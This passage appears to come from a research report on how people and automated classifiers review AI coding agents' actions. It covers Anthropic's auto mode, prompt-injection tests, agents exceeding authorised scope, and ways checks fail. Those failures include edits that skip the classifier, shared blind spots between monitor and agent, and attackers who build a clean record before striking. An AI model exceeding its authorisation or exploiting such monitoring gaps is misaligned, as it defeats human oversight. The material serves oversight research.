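These results come from a simulation, as Turan acknowledges, and he assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real reviewers. If people never tired, escalating everything would be best. If they recovered after a short break, which the formula doesn't include, a higher escalation rate might be safe. In the formula, a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, so the real amount of danger let through could be higher at every escalation rate.

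The actions are also unlike ordinary work, where most of what a coding agent does is routine. About two-thirds of Turan's needed approval or blocking. A guard could remove many more harmless items in ordinary work, so filtering might help more there than the table suggests. But it might also help less if people become careless for reasons that a shorter queue doesn't fix.

Turan's own labels define which actions count as dangerous. When he had a language model judge the actions as three different kinds of reviewer, the three agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and their majority verdict matched his labels 74% of the time. People disagree about such cases too, so a guard can't perfectly match the judgement of all its users. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether an office agent had permission for each of 106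 proposed changes. Their agreement was 0.63 on the same scale, and 28 changes had no clear majority either way.

### How much auto mode lets through

In practice, an automated check has to be good enough to justify sending people fewer items. Anthropic's case for auto mode includes data from real use and an experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did.

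To compare manual approval with auto mode in real use, Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

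These percentages don't show that auto mode caused less harm. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.25% and 2.5%, almost exactly what Anthropic reports, with no difference in harm. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions for each mode. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

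Outside testers provide better evidence on some points. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that worked. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Some of that improvement could come from attacks that Anthropic had already studied. But on the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one missed nearly 8% (6% plus 1.8%). The improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks of the same general kind.

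A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic by running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. However, even without auto mode, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude Code users.

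The independent tests so far are less favourable. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in running and maintaining software systems. Each request made the user's goal clear but left open which items the agent should touch, how far the effects could spread or how risky the action was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

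More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for a clean-up job, it often changed the underlying files directly, which had much the same effect. Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and stopped 31.9% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues say that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. They also ran the test in April, before Anthropic made some of its improvements. Still, people often leave the scope open when they give an agent a quick instruction. Many of the errors also came from auto mode's basic design, which lets some actions through without sending them to the classifier, so a better classifier wouldn't catch those actions.

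### Judging a command by what it does

Wu, Chen and colleagues found a different gap. A developer may ask an agent to rebuild a project with a standard one-line command. The same command can delete only temporary files in one project but also delete the source code in another, because instructions in a separate file determine what it deletes.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a tool hid a harmful effect of this sort, and paired each with a harmless twin that used the same request and command. They ran auto mode through the official Claude Code program but replaced its classifier with a model from OpenAI. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. A stricter check, in which a model read the whole conversation but not the command's effects, let through less harm but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

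Their own system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace. It records which files changed and which connections the command attempted, and a language model compares those effects with the user's request. If the model flags a mismatch, Caper restores the earlier state. Replacing the classifier inside Claude Code with Caper reduced the rate of harm on these tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%, and Caper blocked 2% of their harmless counterparts. On a second set of 682 tasks, which other researchers had created, the rate of harm fell from 14.8% to 10%.

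Wu and colleagues measured the large improvement on a test they designed around the weakness Caper addresses. They didn't test attackers who know about Caper and could make a tool behave differently during the trial run. The system also has to cut off the network while it tries each command, because effects outside the sealed copy, such as a message to a customer, can't be undone.

A developer who sees only the one-line command has the same blind spot as the classifier, unless she opens the file behind it, so the failure of text-only checks isn't a reason to return to ordinary permission prompts. A short list of what the command changed would help her as well as the classifier.

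### AI reviewers and planted errors

Long documents need a different check because nobody can run a supplier assessment in a sealed workspace. The closest tests come from scientific papers.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers by changing some statements and deleting others. He then gave the papers to general-purpose language models and two commercial review tools. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence.

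An omission would be a serious problem in the supplier assessment. If the AI system that compiled it had left out a clause about liability, every page the reviewer read could still be accurate. To notice the gap, she would need the original contracts or a list of what such an assessment should contain.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, which add to the reviewer's workload. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper. Some of the comments that matched no planted error may have pointed to real faults in the original papers, but a person would have to read them to find out. It is therefore unclear whether such a check would save reviewers any attention.

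In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve systems on 30 papers in astrophysics and machine learning with 357 planted errors. The best system caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning, and most systems had false alarm rates below 10%. The choice of model mattered most. With the same instructions, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points.

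Access to the right sources also mattered, at least in astrophysics. The researchers' own system, which had to fetch and read the cited papers, caught 46.7% of the citation errors there, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models already knew the literature. Private contracts aren't published, so a check on the supplier assessment would probably need the originals.

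Both studies used planted errors, and nobody knows how closely these resemble the errors in ordinary documents. Neither study tested people on the same papers, so they can't show whether a tired purchasing manager would do better or worse than 71 out of 100.

### When automated checks fail together

Adding more automated checks works well when they make different mistakes, because one can catch what another misses. But Litvak's eleven ranked systems all missed the same seven errors out of 100. If their misses had been independent, the chance that all eleven would miss a given error would have been about one in 6,500, so together they should have caught practically all 100.

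Pooling still helped a great deal, raising the figure from 71 to 93. But a company that multiplied the miss rates of its checks would badly underestimate how much harmful content gets through.

Ghanem's formula for a reviewer who misses the same items the agent gets wrong also applies to software reviewers. When Anthropic described auto mode's design, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the agent it checks is normally a Claude model too. Models from one company may share blind spots because they share much of their training. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the classifier removes one way for errors to spread between them, but both can still make the same error independently. Neither of Anthropic's articles gives a figure for how often the classifier and the agent are wrong about the same action.

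A shared classifier also makes the same mistakes for everyone who uses it. A careless developer endangers her own project, but her colleagues may be careless about different things. If an attacker finds a kind of action that the classifier always allows, that action will probably work against many users. This is a good reason to keep some fixed rules and technical barriers that don't depend on any model's judgement.

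### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users decide beforehand. A user might tell an agent that it may read her calendar, must ask before spending money and must never delete anything. She still makes the decision, but only once, when she is calm and has time to think.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the idea with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending,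 sending, deleting and reading private information.

The rules gave the weakest protection. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, those with the model blocked 53.9%, and those with rules blocked about 40%. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between reviewing every action and using rules remained reliable, but the difference between using the model and using rules did not.

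Most of the rules postponed the decision, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two of the seven excessive actions without stopping anything useful, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but after counting the time spent writing the rules, the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

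Yan's results also raise a problem for the attention-budget argument. The model in the second group nearly halved the number of prompts and passed every excessive action on to people, but they blocked no more of them than the group that approved everything. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, and in Turan's model a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would still be fresh. If so, people approved many excessive actions for reasons other than fatigue. Some may have thought that calling the airport was a good idea, and sending them fewer requests wouldn't change that.

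The participants had no real money or messages at stake, and four broad categories may have been too coarse for firm decisions, so narrower rules might do better. AWS recommends limiting each standing permission to one specific command or resource, letting the company revoke it, and requiring fresh confirmation for high-risk actions. Almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, but Anthropic found that many of these rules allowed practically anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules while it is on, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.

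Software can write the rules instead, but it sometimes grants too many permissions or too few. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), a small model trained to grant only the permissions each task needed left out at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and a general-purpose Claude model did so in 11%. The agent must then either ask the user for more permissions, which brings the prompts back, or fail to finish the task.

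### Changes that still need a person

Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves, rather than rely on auto mode, before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. It says that a classifier with a 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for someone who has turned the prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

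The two schools therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Mitchell and colleagues would let agents act alone within limits, and Anthropic would keep a person involved in the most serious decisions. They still disagree about the large middle group of commands that are usually harmless but occasionally harmful.

A fixed rule seems safer than leaving the choice to the classifier for the serious decisions. For example, a company can require a named person to approve any change to its customer database, even if auto mode handles everything else. For the middle group, the better choice depends on how carefully the company's developers read prompts now, and a high approval rate alone can't show that.

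## Whether repeated approval is lost attention or earned trust

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. The same rate can also come from users who read carefully or have learned to trust the agent. If an agent rarely proposes anything harmful, a careful reader would approve nearly everything, and someone who has used it for months may have good grounds to expect that the next request is harmless.

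Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests over several months, ten of them harmful. In either case below, the developer reviewing them refuses 290 harmless requests because she wants the work done differently. If she reads everything and stops nine of the ten harmful requests, she approves 97.0% of the total. If she stops none of them, she approves 97.1%. Her employer can't tell from her approval rate whether she is catching harmful requests.

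### A dangerous command in an ordinary session

Anthropic tried to measure attention directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

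The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, the testers and auto mode both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
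|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier for every command would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The other 110 would have passed both.

The testers also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, but they refused six. Some commands were probably hard for both, the kind of overlap that Ghanem's formula penalises. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few difficult ones might explain the whole shortfall.

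Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, and it is the experiment's best evidence for sending people fewer requests.

But most of the failure was there from the start. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved a command that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. Turan's simulated reviewer, by contrast, makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity. If shorter queues only restored a tired reviewer's early performance, she would still approve about five in six dangerous commands.

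The decline is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to show the command. People who click quickly get through more prompts in a session, so the testers who reached fifty prompts may have been less careful from the start.

The test environment probably lowered the catch rate as well, because testers in a practice project had none of their own work to lose if a command wiped the database. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software practitioners, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission requests in a controlled or isolated environment. Some of Anthropic's testers may have made the same judgement, in which case approving almost anything would have been fairly sensible.

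Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The comparison gives no false alarm rate for either side, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's separate test on ordinary work found a false alarm rate of 0.4%, so indiscriminate blocking is an unlikely explanation. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but he notes that the classifier would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

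A catch rate of 13.6% is therefore weak evidence of how developers perform on their own projects. They may do much better there, but their catch rate would have to be more than six times higher to match the classifier's on these commands.

### Prompts, plans and settings

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of its permission prompts. People who had stopped reading altogether wouldn't reject that many plans, so any loss of attention must be specific to the prompts.

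It isn't clear, though, that the plans get a more careful safety check. A user can reject a plan because she prefers another approach, without suspecting any harm. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users may have rejected many of the plans over similar disagreements about the work.

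A developer who trusts her agent with small steps but not with the overall direction would read its plans and approve its prompts with little scrutiny. A developer who finds the prompts too dull to read would do the same, so the gap between 39% and 3% is consistent with both earned trust and lost attention.

Many users also no longer see some or all of the prompts. Among active command-line users, 5% have a rule that allows any shell command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad. The share with rules of some kind has been growing by about one percentage point a week.

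These settings make the 97% figure harder to interpret, because it can include only the prompts that people still see. If the most trusting users have switched prompts off, the figure covers the more cautious users. If rules have removed many routine requests, those that remain are less routine. Either would make 97% more worrying than it first appears, but Anthropic gives no breakdown that would show whether this has happened.

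### Seven months of code review

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed the same reviewers over time. They studied pull requests that coding agents had submitted to public GitHub projects over about seven months in 2025. Their sample was 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. They put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

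Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Over the same span, they asked for changes half as often, and their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The pull requests didn't become smaller. Between the first and second halves of their records, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% less approving, and 20% stayed the same.

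Reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests in January and 41.7% in July. Their approval rate for pull requests that people had written for the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% by June, and was lower still in July, when there were few reviews to count. Reviewers had therefore not simply become more lenient about all code.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues argue that earned trust would lead people to approve more often but still inspect the code as closely as before.

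The number of comments is a poor measure of how closely a reviewer reads, however. Reviewers usually comment when they object to something, so if the code contains fewer faults, a reviewer who reads every line will comment less and approve more. A reviewer who objects only to faults could therefore leave the same record as one who has stopped paying attention.

| Per 100 pull requests | At first | Later, if the code improves | Later, if attention falls |
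|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Faulty and caught | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Approved | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Faulty and approved | 10 | 5 | 15 |

In both later cases she approves 95 pull requests and objects to five, but three times as much faulty code gets through if her attention has fallen. Somebody would have to examine the code itself to know which case applies, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of its quality. The four agents they focused on all received updates during 2025.

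They have some evidence that better code isn't the whole explanation. When they modelled each reviewer's decisions, the number of agent pull requests she had already reviewed seemed to predict approval better than the date did. If the agents had simply improved, the date should have mattered more. But a reviewer's count rises with the date, so their effects are hard to separate, especially since half the reviewers had no more than 17 reviews. Experience could also improve the code a reviewer receives, if she learns which tasks an agent handles well and gives it only those.

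Even in the latest tenth, fewer than half of the reviews ended in approval, so the study is better evidence that the reviewers' standards or the material they reviewed had changed than that they had stopped reading.

### When it makes sense not to check

A reviewer who checks less may be making a reasonable choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, sets out the arithmetic for a short business brief with nine figures in it. Looking up one figure takes three minutes, so a full check takes 27. An error that gets through costs 600 minutes to put right. If *q* is the chance that the brief contains an error, and a full check always finds it, checking pays when

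*q* × 600 > 27, or *q* > 27/600 = 4.5%

Skipping the check saves 27 minutes per brief. It also loses an average of 12 minutes per brief at an error rate of 2%, and 60 minutes at 10%. A reviewer whose drafter had improved from 10% to 2% would be right to stop checking, but to an observer she would look just like someone who had lost interest.

By the same rule, permission prompts are worth reading even when harm is much rarer, because they take so little time to read. Suppose reading a prompt takes ten seconds and the damage from a harmful command takes ten hours to repair. Reading then saves time on average if more than one prompt in 3,600 is harmful. If the reviewer would recognise the danger only one time in five after reading the prompt, the threshold rises to one in 720. People who can't judge shell commands therefore have less reason to read the prompts, and some apparent carelessness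 may come from prompts that are hard to understand.

A reviewer also needs evidence that the error rate is low. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of finding no errors in *k* independent items is (1 − *q*)^*k*, which falls to about 5% when *k* reaches roughly 3/*q*. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 4.5%, she therefore needs to check about 67 briefs in a row properly and find no errors. For a rate of one harmful prompt in 3,600, she would need almost 11,000 properly checked prompts with no errors. A developer who has approved thousands of commands without reading them can't count those approvals, because she knows only that she hasn't noticed any damage.

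Lijo tested part of this reasoning, but on an AI reviewer. He gave a Claude model briefs to check against company filings and told it how much time checking would take and how much time errors would waste. When he also told it the true error rate, it usually checked nothing if the rate was 2%, and it checked every figure if the rate was 10% or higher. He then told it the rate was 3% when it was 30%. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and nine went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. By the times he had set, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and lost 135 to errors.

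This experiment shows how trust can fail without fatigue. Whenever the AI reviewer looked at a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. It missed the other errors because it had a false belief about the drafter and so never looked at the lines that exposed them. The experiment can't show how tired people behave, because the reviewer was a model following instructions that spelled out the costs.

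The rule fails if an adversary chooses when the harmful brief arrives. The reviewer's calculation assumes that the drafter's error rate is stable, so that a clean record is evidence about the next item. But an attacker can wait until she has finished her 67 careful checks and stopped looking. A harmful 68th brief would then get past her, even though the error rate over all 68 is only 1.5%, comfortably below her threshold.

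A longer clean record doesn't solve the problem, since an attacker can build one too. The contributor who inserted the xz Utils backdoor had first spent more than two years building a clean record. The attacker may also choose an item where an error would lose far more than 600 minutes. A reviewer who might face an adversary should therefore keep checking some items at unpredictable times, and check the most damaging kinds of action every time, whatever the agent's record.

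### Whether people look harder when more is at stake

If approval reflects earned trust, people should still slow down for requests that could do serious damage. Many developers say they do. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges, and 64% said they do so for requests they didn't expect.

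About 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim and 21% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee said there was no way to go through all the requests. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may result from fatigue. A tool that turned a run of approvals into a standing permission could keep allowing requests that the user had approved only because they were tired.

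Wu, Wermke and colleagues found less evidence that developers review riskier actions more closely. They asked about seven kinds of agent action, and 64% of developers said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same, so those who were careful with code weren't reliably careful with commands. Developers treated some actions somewhat more cautiously than others, with 21% often approving requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or outside services.

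Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven kinds of action, although by the break-even rule higher stakes should lead to more checking.

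Repeated approval may have an innocent explanation. Wu, Wermke and colleagues note that approving without close review can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk. Developers who know the risks may also prefer to watch the agent as it works, as 57% of the sample said they do. The survey can't establish whether anyone's attention fell during a session, and the researchers leave that as a hypothesis for others to test.

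Both surveys rely on self-reports, which are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment. Three-quarters of Salerno's respondents say they look harder at dangerous requests, yet 86% of Anthropic's testers approved one. The test environment may account for some of the difference. Reviewers also have to read enough of a request to notice the danger before they can look harder. A quarter of Salerno's respondents said they focus on the command or title and a third on the file it names, so they may miss danger elsewhere in the request.

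People can distinguish between requests under other conditions. In Yan's experiment, participants who approved every action separately allowed 88% of the unrequested calls to the airport but only 21% of the public posts announcing that the user was travelling. Their overall catch rate of 59.6% was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers.

Fatigue can't be the only reason for the gap, because two other differences would each make the task harder even for fully rested testers. Anthropic's testers saw commands, whereas Yan described each action in plain language. The testers also saw only one dangerous prompt in a whole session, whereas excessive actions were common in Yan's experiment, and people miss more targets when targets are rare.

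### What doctors do with repeated alerts

Medicine has a longer record of the same dispute. Hospital and clinic software warns doctors about drug interactions and reminds them of overdue tests, and doctors dismiss most of these alerts. Accepting an alert means acting on it, so a doctor who dismisses one is the counterpart of a developer who clicks "approve".

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, separated two explanations for alert fatigue that people often combine. In cognitive overload, a doctor has too much information to sort the useful alerts from the useless ones. In desensitisation, the doctor gets used to the alert itself. The researchers tested both explanations on more than 1.2 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York.

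Clinicians who saw more patients or had more appointments showed no detectable difference in how often they accepted reminders. But the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per appointment. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

They found no general decline in response to new reminders. Of the six reminders they could follow from introduction, only one had a response rate that started high and then fell. It was a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

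Many of the dismissals in these results could have been reasonable, since a second reminder about the same patient often adds nothing. When clinicians had dismissed the first reminder, they dismissed 88% of later ones, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Many seem to have been sticking to an earlier decision. Ancker and colleagues couldn't say whether those decisions were right, because nobody reviewed the dismissed alerts individually.

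They do cite a smaller study in which experts made that judgement for drug interaction alerts. The only factor associated with wrongly dismissing an alert was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. That is better evidence of lost attention than any overall dismissal rate. They also cite a trial of alerts about recruiting patients for research, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Desensitisation may therefore occur with some alerts and not others.

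Some later work makes the distinction harder to see. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of the hospital literature, defines fatigue as including both a high dismissal rate and shallower thinking, so even a well-judged dismissal counts as a symptom. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they dismissed some alerts because they had opened the patient's record to do something else.

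The clinical evidence suggests that removing uninformative prompts could help reviewers of AI agents more than reducing their overall workload. But a prompt that looks like a repeat may not be one. Unlike two clinical reminders about the same overdue test, two identical commands can have different effects, as in the tests of Caper.

### What would tell them apart

A company could learn much more about its reviewers from the share of incorrect output they catch and the share of correct output they accept than from a log of approvals. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) uses these two rates to measure appropriate reliance on AI. An approval log provides neither, because a considered approval looks the same in it as a rubber stamp, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out.

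To estimate what share of items are faulty and what share of those the reviewer catches, an independent person would have to re-examine a random sample without knowing her decisions. The sample should include items from her early months and her recent ones. If she now approves more because the agent makes fewer errors, the share of faulty items will have fallen. If that share is unchanged and she catches fewer of the faulty items, she is paying less attention or has misjudged the agent.

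A reviewer who has correctly worked out that checking is no longer worth the effort will also have a falling catch rate, because she checks less. She should differ from a tired reviewer in how she responds when conditions change. If a new version of the agent starts making more mistakes, she should begin refusing more of its work once she learns of them. She should also read more closely when a mistake would be serious. A break should raise a tired reviewer's catch rate but make little difference to hers.

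Any such test must use harm that the reviewer could have recognised from what she saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. If a developer approves a harmless-looking command that is dangerous because of an earlier step, we learn little about her attention from her mistake.

An audit works best for fairly common faults, such as ordinary bugs in pull requests. If one permission prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one harmful prompt, far too few to estimate a catch rate. For faults that rare, researchers would have to show people dangerous-looking requests on purpose, as Anthropic did. The test would be more informative if the requests appeared at random points in developers' own projects, some early in the day and some after a break, and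 if researchers also counted how often the same people refused harmless requests.

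## Whether length, complexity and unfamiliar languages hide harm inside one item

A reviewer can miss harmful content even when she is rested and has only one item to check. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command early in a session, before repetition could have tired them much. The usual explanations are that the item is too long, too complex or in a language the reviewer reads poorly. Researchers have studied length the longest, and its effect is less straightforward than most advice on review assumes.

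### Short, medium and long answers

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge whether a language model had correctly answered reasoning questions from the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. Each participant saw 15 answers, each with a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had put an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning unchanged. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into thirds by length.

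| Length of answer | Wrong answers that people called wrong (95% interval) | Correct answers that people called wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 29% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 19% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 21% |

These are estimates from a statistical model. They don't follow a straight line, because people caught most errors in answers of medium length. With short answers, people did no better than chance, since they were about as likely to call a correct answer wrong as an incorrect one.

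Friedman and colleagues describe a potential "sweet spot" at medium length, but the evidence for it is weak. The intervals for medium and long answers overlap. With seven wrong answers spread over three lengths, each length had only two or three, so one easy question could have produced the peak. Longer answers also took more time to read, and the researchers didn't measure how much more.

Even the longest answer would fill less than half a page, and the error was always in the conclusion, where readers naturally look. The experiment therefore doesn't show how likely the purchasing manager is to notice a bad clause on page 60 of her supplier assessment. It does give some reason to doubt that shorter items are always safer. A two-sentence summary might not include enough reasoning for her to check the conclusion.

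### Change size in code review

Programmers have had rules about size for much longer. The best known, to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at once, comes from a study at Cisco Systems in the 2000s. Jason Cohen, the founder of Smart Bear Software, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that 50 developers did 2,500 reviews over ten months using his company's review tool. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a change exceeded 200 lines.

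The article openly omits the statistical methods behind this conclusion and refers readers to a book. The drop could mean either that reviewers missed more defects in large changes or that large changes contained fewer defects per line, as when a developer renames something across a hundred files.

Later work mostly supports the general advice. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites one study in which reviews of smaller changes were more effective and another in which larger changes scored worse on every measure of effectiveness. It also quotes Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large. The Linux project asks contributors to submit each logical change separately and suggests a limit of 100 lines, according to *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022).

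Time is part of the reason. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that reviewers should read no more than 200 lines an hour. At that pace, the 3,000-line pull request would take 15 hours, and hardly anyone will spend two working days on it.

But small changes get poor reviews too. Most review tools list files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether file order matters by giving 106 people, most of them software developers, a change of five short files. The first and last files each had one bug, and the researchers swapped those two files for about half of the participants.

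One bug was a missing case in a discount rule. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. For the other bug, a missing instruction that let one case run into the next, the rates were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About three-quarters of the participants believed the bugs' position had made no difference to them.

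The whole change was fewer than 300 lines, within the limit from the Cisco study, but only 26 of the 106 participants found both bugs, and 30 found neither. Reviewers also miss bugs in real code. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites a study in which 54% to 56% of code reviews missed bugs.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) is the largest study of file order and size, covering 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. It found that each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds of a given file receiving any comment by about 8.7%. The reductions compound, so a file in a 20-file pull request has about a quarter of the odds it would have in a five-file one.

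Comments are a rough sign of attention, but in this study files that later needed a bug fix had been slightly more likely to receive them, perhaps because reviewers comment more on difficult code.

Rahman and colleagues also found that later bug fixes were least common after pull requests of about ten files. The next change to a file was a bug fix 35% of the time after a ten-file pull request, compared with more than 60% after one of two or three files and over 59% after one of 20 or more. A very small change may show the reviewer too little of the surrounding code. However, the researchers counted a file as faulty whenever the next pull request to change it fixed a bug in it, even if the earlier change hadn't caused that bug. The association between size and later fixes was also weak overall, so this evidence doesn't justify aiming for ten files.

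### When the difficulty is in the connections

A long item may be hard to review mainly because its parts depend on one another. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Of the nine factors that distinguished them, the best predictor was the number of folders the change touched, with reviewers more likely to miss the defect when there were more folders.

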